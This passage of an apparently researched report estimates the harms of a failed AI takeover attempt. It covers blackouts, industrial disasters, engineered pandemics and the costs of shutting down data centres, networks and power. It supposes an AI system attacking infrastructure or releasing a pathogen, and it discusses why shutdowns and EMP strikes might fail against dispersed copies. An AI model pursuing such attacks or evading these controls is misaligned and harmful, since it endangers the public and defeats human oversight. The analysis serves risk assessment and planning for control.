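At first, the main problem would be moving grain from farms and silos to cities whose shops hold only a few days' supply, rather than a shortage of food. An adult can get enough calories from about 0.65 kilograms of maize a day, so 340 million people would need roughly 80 million tonnes a year. American farmers harvest more than four times that much in a typical year, mostly for animal feed, fuel and export. A diet of maize alone would cause illness, but it would kill people much more slowly than having no food.

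Later harvests would be smaller. In 2024, Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated that a worldwide loss of industry would reduce yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat by 35–48%, with deeper cuts in the regions that rely most on machinery and chemicals. They did not estimate deaths. Even half the usual maize harvest would contain more than enough calories for the US population, but farmers might well be unable to gather and deliver it.

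Water could run out sooner, because most cities need electricity to pump and treat it, and backup generators stop when their fuel runs out. Bottled water and tankers helped Puerto Ricans survive long interruptions, and much of that help came from the mainland. In a national blackout, no comparable region could send help, and people leaving the cities would need food and water wherever they went.

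At ten deaths per million people per day, about 1.2 million Americans would die in a year. The true number would almost certainly be higher, because that rate comes from places that outsiders could help. Tens of millions could die if water and food distribution collapsed for months. But the 90% claim also requires that almost nothing is repaired, imported or improvised for a year. The claim is neither a forecast nor an upper bound. An AI system that caused such a blackout would also cut power to its own data centres in the country, unless they had a protected supply.

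### The deadliest industrial disasters

A gas leak at a single industrial plant can kill thousands of people, even without a blackout. On the night of 2–3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and more than 500,000 people were exposed. The state government first put the death toll at 2,259. Later official counts exceeded 5,000, and campaigners put the total at up to 25,000, including people who died years later from their injuries. Union Carbide has long blamed sabotage by an employee, but Indian investigators and many independent experts reject that explanation.

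The Banqiao dam in Henan, China, failed in August 1975 after a typhoon brought about a metre of rain in three days. The official count is about 26,000 drowned. Higher estimates, up to about 230,000, include people who later died of hunger and disease in the flooded area. About 60 other dams failed in the same storm, so the death toll usually attributed to Banqiao isn't strictly that of a single site.

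Both disasters depended on several things going wrong together. At Bhopal, the plant stored a large amount of a very poisonous chemical beside crowded, flimsy housing. Its main safety systems were switched off or out of order, and the gas reached people while they slept. At Banqiao, the typhoon filled the reservoirs and cut communications, so many villages had no warning.

A computer attack can't create most of those conditions, such as a storm, homes close to a factory or a weak dam wall. Opening a dam's gates can cause a dangerous flood, but the water escapes far more slowly than it would if the wall collapsed. Warnings also save many lives. In February 2017, officials evacuated about 188,000 people below the Oroville dam in California when its spillways were failing, and nobody drowned.

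An attacker could still choose a site where conditions are bad. In the early 2000s, the US Environmental Protection Agency listed 123 chemical plants where the worst possible release could threaten more than a million people. Those figures greatly overstate how many people a leak would reach, because they count everyone within a circle around the plant, and the wind would carry a gas cloud over only part of it. Poorly maintained dams also remain deadly. In September 2023, a storm destroyed two dams above Derna, Libya, killing at least 4,000 people and leaving thousands more missing.

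An AI system might also block warnings or attack several sites at once. Ten disasters as deadly as Bhopal would kill between about 20,000 and 250,000 people, depending on which estimate of Bhopal's death toll is right. But the attacker would need ten sites that each had dangerous material, many people nearby and safety equipment that failed.

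## How deadly could an engineered pandemic be?

An engineered pandemic is a worldwide outbreak of a disease that someone deliberately created or altered. Researchers usually treat it as the largest harm a failed takeover attempt could leave behind, because it could reach every country and would keep spreading after the AI system that started it was shut down. By contrast, the gas at Bhopal and the flood at Banqiao could reach only people nearby.

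History also points to disease. As Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, note, disease outbreaks have caused the largest death tolls on record. The toll of a new one would depend on three numbers:

deaths = population × share infected × infection fatality rate

### How many people would catch it

Epidemiologists estimate the share infected with the final-size equation:

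z = 1 − exp(−R₀z)

R₀ is the reproduction number in a population with no immunity, and z is the share of people who eventually catch the disease. Suppose each infected person has an average of two contacts close enough to pass on the disease, so R₀ is 2. If 80% of people catch it, the average person has 1.6 such contacts with someone infectious. When contacts happen at random, the chance of having none is exp(−1.6), or about 20%, which matches the 20% who escaped. *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) also describes the equation as a condition that the two sides agree. When R₀ is 2, about 80% is the only share above zero that satisfies it.

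New infections start to fall once half the population is immune and R drops below 1. But people who are already infectious keep passing the disease on, which raises the total share infected from 50% to 80%.

In a population of 8.2 billion, a pathogen with an R₀ of 2 and an infection fatality rate of 1% would kill about 65 million people. The table shows other combinations.

| R₀ | Share infected | Deaths at 1% fatality | At 10% | At 30% |
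|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 14 million | 140 million | 430 million |
| 1.5 | 58% | 48 million | 480 million | 1.4 billion |
| 2 | 80% | 65 million | 650 million | 2.0 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 77 million | 770 million | 2.3 billion |
| 5 | 99% | 81 million | 810 million | 2.4 billion |

The share of people infected rises steeply as R₀ increases just above 1, then levels off. Above an R₀ of about 3, a more contagious disease would kill few extra people in this model, since almost everyone catches it anyway. Deaths keep rising with the infection fatality rate, so the largest estimates of deaths depend mostly on how lethal the disease is.

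The equation rests on strong assumptions. *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) lists random mixing and equal susceptibility among them. The equation also assumes that the population is large, that people who recover stay immune, and that transmission doesn't change over time. According to *Mathematical models of SIR disease spread* (2016), this simple derivation fails if the season or the current number of cases affects whether one person infects another. In a real pandemic, people change their behaviour when they see others dying, so the equation is best read as describing what would happen if nobody reacted.

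It also gives no dates. Sixty-five million deaths over three months would overwhelm hospitals far more than the same number over three years, and overwhelmed hospitals would push the fatality rate up.

### Distancing, immunity and vaccines

A version of the equation in *Optimal vaccination at high reproductive numbers* (2022) covers populations in which some people have protection. For two groups that mix at random, it becomes:

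1 − z = (1 − v) × exp(−R₀z) + v × exp(−εR₀z)

Here v is the share of people protected when the outbreak begins, and ε is how susceptible they remain. An ε of 0 means full immunity, and an ε of 0.2 means that each exposure is 80% less likely to infect them. The table applies both versions to a disease with an R₀ of 2 and a fatality rate of 1%. The measures in the table are invented.

| Measure | Share infected | Deaths |
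|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 65 million |
| People have a quarter fewer contacts throughout | 58% | 48 million |
| A quarter of people are already immune | 44% | 36 million |
| A treatment halves the fatality rate | 80% | 33 million |
| Half the population has a vaccine with an ε of 0.2 | 22% | 18 million |

The second and third measures both reduce R from 2 to 1.5 at the start, but immunity saves more lives because immune people can't catch the disease later. If people cut their contacts by more than half and kept this up, R would fall below 1 and the outbreak would shrink.

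Temporary distancing achieves much less unless something replaces it. If a lockdown ended after 5% of people had caught the disease, and everyone then went back to normal, about 78% would eventually be infected, compared with 80% without the lockdown. A lockdown therefore helps mainly by giving researchers time to develop vaccines and treatments.

Researchers disagree about how many lives the COVID-19 vaccines saved. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in their first year, or 19.8 million when measured by excess deaths. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that vaccines had saved about 2.5 million lives up to October 2024. The two teams made very different assumptions about how lethal the virus was by the time people received their doses.

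*From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, an epidemic is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. If half the population were three times as susceptible as the other half, a disease with an R₀ of 2 would infect about 68% of people instead of 80%, because the most susceptible people catch it early and those who remain are harder to infect.

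But the result depends on which average the researcher holds fixed. If the comparison instead matches the average exposure people can take before they fall ill, a uniform population would have a lower R₀ of 1.5 and only 58% would catch the disease, so variation between people would make the epidemic look worse.

Who mixes with whom can matter even more. In *Bounds on R_0 and final epidemic size*, Bizzotto, Ball and Britton (2026) calculate the range of possible outcomes when researchers know how many people each group infects but not which groups those people belong to. If members of one group infect 1.5 people on average and members of another group of equal size infect 3, the formulas allow anywhere from 29% to 85% of the population to be infected by the end. The extremes require unusual mixing patterns, but a researcher who knew only the two averages could not rule them out.

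### Three historical pandemics

| Pandemic | Deaths | Share of population | Same share of 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 14th century | No reliable count | 30–60% of Europeans | 2.5–4.9 billion |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 17–100 million | 1–5.5% of the world | 80–450 million |
| COVID-19, 2020–23 | 22 million excess deaths | 0.3% of the world | 23 million |

The last column only shows scale. It isn't a forecast, since antibiotics can now treat the disease that caused the Black Death, and many of the deaths in 1918 came from bacterial infections that followed the flu.

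The death toll of the Black Death is the least certain. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say only that it killed more than 25% of Europeans. Historians work from tax and church records, which survive for only some places. In 2022, Adam Izdebski and colleagues used ancient pollen to trace how much land people were farming, and found that farming collapsed in some regions but continued or even expanded in others. The death rate across the continent may therefore have been lower than in the best-documented towns.

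Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite more than 50 million deaths from the 1918 flu, while the economist Robert Barro and colleagues estimated 39 million, or 2% of the world's population. Estimates still vary widely because many countries, including China, kept poor records. Unlike COVID-19, the 1918 flu killed many young adults, so it killed a larger share of the workforce than its death toll suggests.

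The most recent figures for COVID-19 come from the World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), which puts excess deaths at 22.1 million for 2020 to 2023, over three times the 7.0 million that countries reported as COVID-19 deaths. The worst year was 2021, when 10.4 million more people died than expected, an excess of 17.9%. By 2023, COVID-19 was no longer among the world's ten leading causes of death (Anderson, *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World's Top 10 Causes Of Death*, 2026), but there were still 3.3 million excess deaths that year.

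Even these figures are partly modelled. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) explains that countries differed in how much they tested and how they certified deaths, and that the team had to predict total deaths where records were incomplete. In 2023, only about a fifth of deaths worldwide had useful information on the cause. Reassuringly, a separate team's estimate, in the Global Burden of Disease project's *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, is 9.97 million excess deaths for 2021, within 5% of the WHO figure.

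Covid-19's toll varied widely between countries. In 2021, Bulgaria had about 700 excess deaths per 100,000 people. Over 2020 and 2021 combined, seven countries and territories, including New Zealand, Iceland and Japan, had fewer deaths than expected. Age explains some of the variation, because excess mortality was ten times higher among people aged 85 or over than among younger adults, according to NDTV Profit's *World Saw 22.1 Million Excess Deaths From All Causes During Covid-19 Pandemic* (2026).

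Sierra Leone is a more puzzling case. *High SARS-CoV-2 seroincidence but low excess COVID mortality in Sierra Leone* reports that many people there caught the virus, but estimates only about 6,900 excess deaths among people aged 30 or over in three years, with a range of 1,500 to 15,000. An infection fatality rate therefore depends on the population as well as the disease, and applying a single rate to the whole world can be badly wrong.

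Early estimates of R₀ for COVID-19 were mostly between 2 and 3, and the fatality rate was below 1%. With those values of R₀ and a fatality rate of 0.5–1%, the simple equation would give 33–77 million deaths in today's population, or 1.5 to 3.5 times WHO's estimate. Distancing, vaccines and young populations in many countries would be expected to make the actual toll lower, but nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. People also caught the virus more than once, which the equation doesn't account for.

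### The economic cost

In January 2021, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the world to lose $22 trillion of output from 2020 to 2025 because of COVID-19, according to the German broadcaster DW. A year later, *A Disrupted Global Recovery* (Gopinath, 2022) gave the IMF's estimate as $13.8 trillion through 2024. Both estimates compare output with pre-pandemic forecasts. The lower one equals about 14% of world output in 2021.

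A widely quoted estimate is higher, at $16.2 trillion, though it covers only the United States. That was about 90% of a year's American output. Cutler and Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, added the value of lives and health to lost output. Their *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”* puts lost output at $7.6 trillion over a decade. Harvard Magazine's *Economic damages of pandemic estimated at $16 trillion* lists another $2.6 trillion for long-term illness and $1.6 trillion for mental health, which leaves about $4.4 trillion for premature deaths.

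Cutler and Summers expected the pandemic to be largely under control by autumn 2021, but it killed many more Americans after that. They erred in the other direction on the economy by relying on an official July 2020 forecast that was too pessimistic. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, later cited projections that put the total shortfall for 2020 to 2024 at 5.8% of GDP, lower than forecast partly because of government stimulus.

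No comparable worldwide total exists for the older pandemics. Barro and colleagues estimated that the 1918 flu reduced GDP by 6% in the typical country. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, although COVID-19 killed a much smaller share of people. Economic losses don't rise in proportion to deaths, because much of the loss comes from people staying at home, which they may do whether a disease kills one in 200 or one in 20. Multiplying the losses from COVID-19 by ten is therefore not a safe way to estimate the losses from a pandemic with ten times the deaths. In a deadly enough pandemic, output would also fall because too few people would be alive or willing to work.

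### Published estimates for something worse

Published figures for the death toll of a deliberate or accidental pandemic range from a few million to most of humanity. The last column of the table below shows the fatality rate needed to reach each toll if R₀ were 2 and nobody reacted.

| Estimate | Deaths | Basis | Fatality rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone attacker causes an epidemic (GovAI) | About 2 million on average, by implication | Simple model | 0.03%, or a deadlier outbreak that stops early |
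| A natural virus escapes from a laboratory | 4–80 million | Risk assessment cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 0.06–1.2% |
| An altered pathogen escapes | Up to 1 billion | Suggestion cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 15% |
| An AI system releases a lethal virus (Stix and colleagues) | 25–35% of humanity | Comparison with the Black Death | 31–44% |
| Worst case (80,000 Hours) | Over 50% of humanity | Argument about future biotechnology | Over 63% |

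The first row comes from GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which estimates a rise in the annual probability of such an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this rise with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. Dividing 10,000 by the increase of half a percentage point gives 2 million deaths per epidemic. The forecasts behind the report's estimate were all highly uncertain. The last row comes from *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. For the claim in that row to be true, the disease would have to kill more than half of the people it infected, even if everyone on Earth caught it.

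Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is among the most worried experts. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he points out that COVID-19 killed more people than any nuclear device could, although it was comparatively mild. He writes that some natural viruses have been about as contagious as the early versions of the COVID-19 virus and have killed over 30% of the people they infected. In the table of deaths above, such a disease would kill 2.0 to 2.3 billion people if nobody reacted.

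Esvelt most fears several pandemics at once, which he thinks could threaten the stability of civilisation. If essential workers died or stayed at home, the supply of food, water and power could fail, and people who were never infected would die too. He adds that this outcome is neither inevitable nor "even especially likely".

Millett and Snyder-Beattie tried to estimate the frequency of extreme events by extending patterns from past conflicts. In data on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, attacks with ten times as many casualties are about a third as common. If that pattern held at every scale, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Wars follow a similar pattern, which implies that one war in 10,000 would kill that many. On these assumptions, most expected deaths come from a few enormous events.

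This method assumes that the death toll has no upper limit, so it can't be used to find one. It also extrapolates far beyond the data. The paper's example of an attack with over 1,000 casualties is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which injured thousands of people but killed 14. The deadliest biological attack that Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe is a wartime outbreak in China with an estimated 30,000 deaths. They call their models rough guesses that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks part 13* that even these guesses have little credible support.

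In a 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, and a higher chance if AI systems gained certain skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that the question was about 2028. The 100,000-death threshold is less than 0.5% of COVID-19's toll, so the answers are of little use for estimating how bad the worst case might be. Forecasters in another of the institute's exercises, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, disagreed widely on a similar question.

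In an earlier tournament, held in 2022, forecasters considered much larger death tolls. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median biology expert gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the deaths of over 10% of humanity within a few years. The median superforecaster gave 0.8%. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about four for a catastrophe and by a factor of 100 for extinction, for which they had less evidence.

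### Could design escape the limits of nature?

The main argument that nature limits pandemics is that a pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to spread, so natural selection may favour milder forms. Someone who designs a pathogen doesn't have to favour milder forms. Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that each worst-case trait already exists in some disease. Some diseases kill nearly everyone who goes without treatment, and others have reached more than 95% of a population. They know of no disease that combines these extremes, but they think advances in biotechnology might make one possible.

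Esvelt argues in Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* that even if a designed disease evolved to become milder as it spread, it would not do so fast enough to help. He asks readers to imagine a virus 10, 20 or 50 times as lethal as COVID-19. If COVID-19 killed 0.5% of the people it infected, these viruses would kill 5%, 10% and 25%.

Sceptics doubt that anyone could combine such traits reliably. A change that makes a pathogen more dangerous in one respect may weaken it in another, and results in laboratory animals don't always hold for people. The designer can't test how a disease would spread among people without starting an epidemic. The Soviet Union ran a large programme to make biological weapons more dangerous than natural diseases, but no one has seen whether such a weapon would work as intended in a pandemic. An AI system might predict these effects better than human scientists,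 or it might make confident mistakes.

Uneven spread and isolation offer some protection. In 1918, the governor of American Samoa closed the islands to infected ships, and nobody there died of the flu. Nearby Western Samoa let a ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. New Zealand and Iceland used border controls against COVID-19 with similar success. But the 1918 flu still reached almost every human community, and few countries today could stay closed for long without imported fuel, medicine or food.

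The strongest evidence for very high death rates comes from Native American peoples after contact with Europeans. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite population losses of 86% among the Massachusett, 95% among the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98% among the Western Abenaki. These peoples had no immunity and faced several new diseases at once. War, hunger and displacement also contributed to the losses. Scholars had to estimate the original populations from scattered records. The losses show that disease can help destroy nearly all of a community, but not that it could do so everywhere at once.

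Human response is the hardest factor to predict. A disease that killed one in five people would frighten people into avoiding each other much sooner than COVID-19 did, and governments would probably accept far stricter rules. If R₀ were 3, people would have to cut their contacts by more than two-thirds to make the outbreak shrink. That may be possible for office workers, but nurses and the people who run power stations can't do their jobs from home. The fear that slows the disease could also keep them away from work, and others could then die for lack of medical care or electricity.

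| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Pandemics can kill 1–5% of humanity | Historical records, with wide ranges |
| Disease can kill most of a local population | Historical reconstructions, mixed with war and hunger |
| Quarantine can protect isolated places | Good records from 1918 and from COVID-19 |
| Evolution limits how deadly natural pandemics are | Theory and some observations, with exceptions |
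| Design could combine the worst traits | Argument and laboratory results, with no human epidemic to test them |
| People would react strongly enough to stop a far deadlier disease | Plausible from past behaviour, but untested at that level |
| Essential services would collapse | Argument, with no modern example on a national scale |

None of the usual ways to set an upper bound on deaths gives an agreed figure. The only undisputed physical limit is the number of people alive. The Black Death is the worst well-documented precedent on a continental scale, but a designed disease might not resemble it. Models' estimates depend on the fatality rate and the response to the outbreak that they assume, and researchers have no data on either for a pathogen that doesn't exist. Multiplying infections by the fatality rate doesn't give an upper bound either, because it leaves out deaths from a lack of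 food, water or medical care.

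## What would it cost to shut down networks and data centres to stop an AI?

Companies and governments could try to stop a takeover attempt by switching off the computers and networks that the AI system runs on. The harm this causes depends mostly on how much they switch off. Shutting down one laboratory's test servers mainly affects the laboratory, while cutting off a country's electricity harms everyone in it.

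Gruetzemacher sorts these responses into three classes, according to how much critical infrastructure they restrict.

| What the authorities shut down | Class | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's systems, up to a single data centre | 0 | The developer and its customers |
| Selected data centres in many places | 1 | Businesses that use AI or rent computing power |
| A national network | 1 | Most of one country's economy |
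| The global internet | 1 | Most of the world economy |
| Electric power | 2 | Everyone, especially people who depend on medical equipment |

He expects a large jump between the first two rows. If closing one data centre doesn't stop an incident, the AI has probably spread widely or involves many cooperating agents, so closing two or three more would rarely be enough.

The cause of the incident also affects how a shutdown should start. For accidents, such as automated systems that drive each other out of control, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading, because the danger ends once the systems are disconnected. Against an AI system that resists control, he recommends that officials escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified the threat is gone. He thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2,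 where a shutdown triggered by a false alarm could itself be catastrophic.

### One developer's systems

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 over safety concerns. In July, for example, OpenAI halted its cybersecurity tests after the Hugging Face break-in.

Pauses like these mainly delay research. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on computing for research and pauses a quarter of that computing for two weeks. The idle computers would cost it about $190 million. The company would lose less if it used them for other work, and more if the delay let a competitor launch a product first. But for the economy as a whole, the competitor's gain would offset part of that loss.

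Voluntary pauses are a poor guide to the cost of a forced shutdown. A company that pauses voluntarily chooses the timing and can keep serving its customers. It could do neither if a government closed its data centres without warning.

### AI data centres

One way to estimate the cost of stopping all AI computing is to start with what customers pay for it:

daily loss = annual AI sales ÷ 365 × output lost for each dollar of sales

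If AI companies sold $150 billion of services a year (an illustrative figure), a one-day halt would stop about $410 million of sales. Customers usually gain more from a service than they pay for it. If customers lost three dollars of output for each dollar of lost sales, the economy would lose about $1.2 billion a day.

A second estimate starts from how much people depend on AI. World output is about $111.3 trillion a year, or $305 billion a day. If people who use AI at work produced a tenth of that, and got 10% less done without it, the world would lose 1% of its output, or about $3 billion a day. The two estimates measure the same loss, so they can't be added. Both rest on invented inputs, but they suggest that stopping AI computing alone would cost a few billion dollars a day at most, as long as workers could return to older methods.

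The cost could be much higher if the authorities couldn't separate AI from other computing. Many data centres also run ordinary websites, payment systems and company software. A failure in one Amazon cloud region in October 2025 cost American companies an estimated $500–650 million in about 15 hours. A government that closed whole data centres in dozens of places would cause many such failures at once.

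A halt will also become more expensive as dependence on AI grows. An office worker can write a report without AI, but a hospital or factory that has replaced its specialists with AI may have nobody left who can do the work. In the extreme case of a fully automated economy, the cost might approach the $16.7 trillion that Stix and colleagues estimated.

Closing data centres may not be enough. Gruetzemacher notes that Class 1 measures depend on the AI needing infrastructure that the authorities can find and control. A sophisticated system might have spread to home computers and other devices, and the authorities would then have to consider cutting the networks between them.

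### A national network

Governments have often shut down the internet during protests, wars and school exams, and several groups have estimated what this costs. Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, draws on academic research into how internet access affects economic output.

| Connectivity | Average output per person | Loss per 10 million people per day | Share of daily output in Deloitte's example |
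|---|---|---|---|
| High | $43,500 | $23.6 million | 1.9% |
| Medium | $16,500 | $6.6 million | 1% |
| Low | $6,000 | $0.6 million | 0.4% |

West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, a study for the Brookings Institution, used a simpler formula:

daily loss = a day's output × the internet's share of the economy × 2.54

The 2.54 represents each dollar lost directly plus $1.54 lost elsewhere. West took the $1.54 from an estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 other jobs. Using a 6% share for the United States, he calculated that a week offline would cost at least $54.1 billion, about 15% of the country's output that week.

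For a rich country, West's method gives a loss about eight times as high as Deloitte's. Deloitte estimated how much the internet adds to output, while West treated everything the internet sector produces as lost and then added knock-on losses. He made no allowance for customers who buy the next day instead, but he also left out the lost productivity of workers in other industries and any damage to investors' confidence. Deloitte cautions that its figures may be an upper bound for very short shutdowns, because the underlying research covers longer periods, and that long or repeated shutdowns probably do much more harm.

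West applied his method to 81 shutdowns in 19 countries between July 2015 and June 2016 and estimated that they cost $2.4 billion, the figure in his paper's title. Many of these shutdowns affected only one region or blocked a single app. The 36 that cut off whole countries lasted about 20 days in total and cost an estimated $295 million. But West calculated these losses with his formula, so they can't be used to test it.

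Iran's 2026 shutdown is a better test because people inside the country made their own estimates. The government cut Iran off from the global internet on 28 February, after American and Israeli air strikes began, and started restoring access 88 days later. For nearly all of the first 52 days, cross-border traffic stayed below 1% of its normal level, according to RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*. Iran has more than 90 million people, and its shutdown was the longest national one since Libya's in 2011.

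| Estimate for Iran | Loss per day | Loss over 88 days |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications minister, core digital economy only | $35 million | $3.1 billion |
| NetBlocks, direct losses | $37 million | $3.3 billion |
| Chamber of Commerce official, direct losses | $30–40 million | $2.6–3.5 billion |
| Same official, with indirect losses | $70–80 million or $100–120 million | $6.2–7.0 billion or $8.8–10.6 billion |
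| Deloitte's rate for medium connectivity | $59 million | $5.2 billion |

The fourth row has two ranges because news outlets disagree about what the official meant. BirGün's *İran'da internet kesintisinin bilançosu* says $70–80 million is the indirect loss alone, so the direct loss would be added to it. Iran International's *اینترنت، معیشت و میلیاردها دلار زیان؛ روایت ۸۸ روز خاموشی* says $70–80 million is the total.

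The first three estimates are close, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, calculates losses with an online tool that builds on West's method, according to Advocacy Assembly's *Unveiling the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*. Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026) reports NetBlocks' estimate after 48 days as $1.8 billion. Its estimate for the full 88 days is almost the same per day, although real daily losses would change as some firms ran out of savings and others found local customers. The minister had also given nearly the same daily figure in January, for an earlier shutdown. Nobody has separated the effect of the shutdown from that of the war.

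Iran's economy produces very roughly $1 billion a day, though the collapse of its currency makes any dollar figure uncertain. The direct losses would then be about 4% of output, and the total losses 7–12%. These estimates are well above Deloitte's percentages but mostly below the 12% or so that West's formula would give for a typical developing country.

Some people's losses were much more severe than the average. Iran International cites an Associated Press report that some small businesses lost up to 90% of their income. The Chamber of Commerce official said 300,000–500,000 people who worked for small businesses that depend on the internet could lose their jobs.

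A shutdown to stop an AI system would probably have to cut off more than Iran's did. Iranians could still use a domestic network for local messaging and banking, according to Ynet's *Iran gradually restores internet after record 88-day blackout*, and the government let favoured institutions and paying businesses reach the global internet. Those exceptions limited the losses. But an AI system already inside the country could use the domestic network too, and any exception might let it reach the global internet.

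The United States produces about $80 billion of goods and services a day, so a national internet shutdown that cost 1.9–15% of output would cost roughly $1.5–12 billion a day. Service could return quickly if the equipment was undamaged. Iran's connectivity reached 86% of the normal level by the evening of the day it began to reconnect.

### The global internet

No one has ever shut down the whole internet, so any estimate of what a one-day shutdown would cost has to use the same methods.

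| Method | Share of a day's world output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's percentage for a highly connected country | 1.9% | $5.8 billion |
| Deloitte's dollar rate for a highly connected country | 6.3% | $19 billion |
| West's formula with the American 6% share | 15% | $46 billion |
| All economic activity stops | 100% | $305 billion |

The second row multiplies $23.6 million per 10 million people by the world population of 8.2 billion. This misapplies Deloitte's method by treating a person in a poor country as losing as many dollars as a person in a rich one. The first row is closer to what Deloitte's research implies, but still a little high, because poorer countries lose a smaller share of their output.

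Both methods probably underestimate the cost of a global shutdown for other reasons too. They date from 2016, and businesses depend more on the internet now. They were also designed for a shutdown in one country while the rest of the world keeps working. In a global shutdown, a company couldn't ask a foreign office or supplier to take over its work. So a first-day loss in the tens of billions of dollars is more plausible than $5.8 billion.

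The $305 billion is an upper bound on the world's lost output that day. The actual loss would be far smaller, because farms, building sites and many factories can work offline for a day, and people would catch up on some of the missed work. But the bound doesn't cover harm that appears afterwards, such as spoiled food, damaged machinery or a bank run that starts when customers regain access to their accounts.

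None of these figures includes deaths, such as those of people who can't call an ambulance. If rich countries, with about 1.3 billion people, lost all emergency calls for a day, almost 10,000 people would die, based on the rough death rate from Australia's Optus failure. Engineers might keep some calls working, but deaths could still matter as much as lost output.

It is also doubtful that anyone could shut down the whole internet. The most detailed public assessment is Vermeer's RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). It considers only options with global reach that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice, against an AI system that threatened humanity or the survival of the US government.

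Vermeer concludes that a shutdown would probably be incomplete. The internet has few central points of failure, and many of the companies that run its main routes are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the equipment would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites worldwide, and some traffic would still get through on private cables and satellite links. Other measures would mainly disable services that help people navigate the internet, which a capable AI system might not need.

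A shutdown would be more certain to harm people than to harm the AI system. According to Vermeer, the functions that depend on the internet include financial systems, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the control of critical infrastructure. Responders would also have to coordinate the rest of their work without it. A partial shutdown could still be useful if it slowed the AI system's spread or made it harder for distant copies to work together. But a government that expected to shut down the internet completely would cause most of the harm of a full shutdown and get only part of the benefit.

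### Electric power

If an AI system survives a network shutdown, the authorities might consider cutting its power. An Iranian official has described a similar escalation, though for a different purpose. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that a deputy communications minister said the state would have to cut off electricity in a crisis if Starlink, a satellite internet service, became widespread. The government can switch off the cables and phone masts it controls, but not satellites owned by a foreign company.

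Cutting power to one data centre does little harm to anyone else, but cutting it to a whole country is the clearest example of a Class 2 response. Based on the rough death rate in past blackouts, a national blackout in the United States would kill about 3,400 people a day at first, and it could stop most of the country's $80 billion of daily output. Gruetzemacher would reserve such measures for cases where AI systems are about to disempower humanity.

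Vermeer also assessed a more extreme option, using the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions to disable electronics. Like an internet shutdown, this would probably be incomplete. Buildings weaken the pulse, and the materials used for large data centres may do so especially well. Many devices also have some protection against electrical surges. Without trying it, nobody can know how much equipment would fail. A single explosion would strongly affect only a small area, so reaching a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions.

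A pulse might do more harm to people than to the AI system, because power lines are more exposed than computers inside a building. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer argues that the attack would make sense only if it weakened the AI system more than it weakened humanity's ability to fight back. If the system had backups or protected machines, people might destroy their own communications and power supply for nothing. He thinks the conditions for success are extremely unlikely to all be met, and that cutting power to particular data centres or regions would probably be better if responders knew where the AI system was.

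### Why a shutdown may have to be repeated

If the authorities restore services before they have removed every copy of the AI system, they may need another shutdown, so a longer first shutdown can cost less overall. Suppose a global internet shutdown costs $40 billion a day, and each five-day shutdown gives responders a 50% chance of removing every copy. They would need two shutdowns on average, at a total cost of $400 billion. If two more days of searching raised the chance to 80%, each shutdown would cost $280 billion, but they would need only 1.25 on average, for a total of $350 billion. Counting the harm the AI system would do between shutdowns would favour the longer shutdown further.

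That calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that each extra day costs the same. In practice, stocks of food and medicine would shrink, and the public would be less willing to accept a second shutdown.

Gruetzemacher suggests that computers should restart in a restricted "safe mode" until responders have checked them. Vermeer also discusses specialised AI programs that would hunt down the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Nobody has built such a tool for this purpose, and Vermeer warns that people might lose control of it too. Gruetzemacher thinks these programs would be more useful for removing an AI system that responders have already contained than for stopping it in the first place.

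### Acting early or waiting

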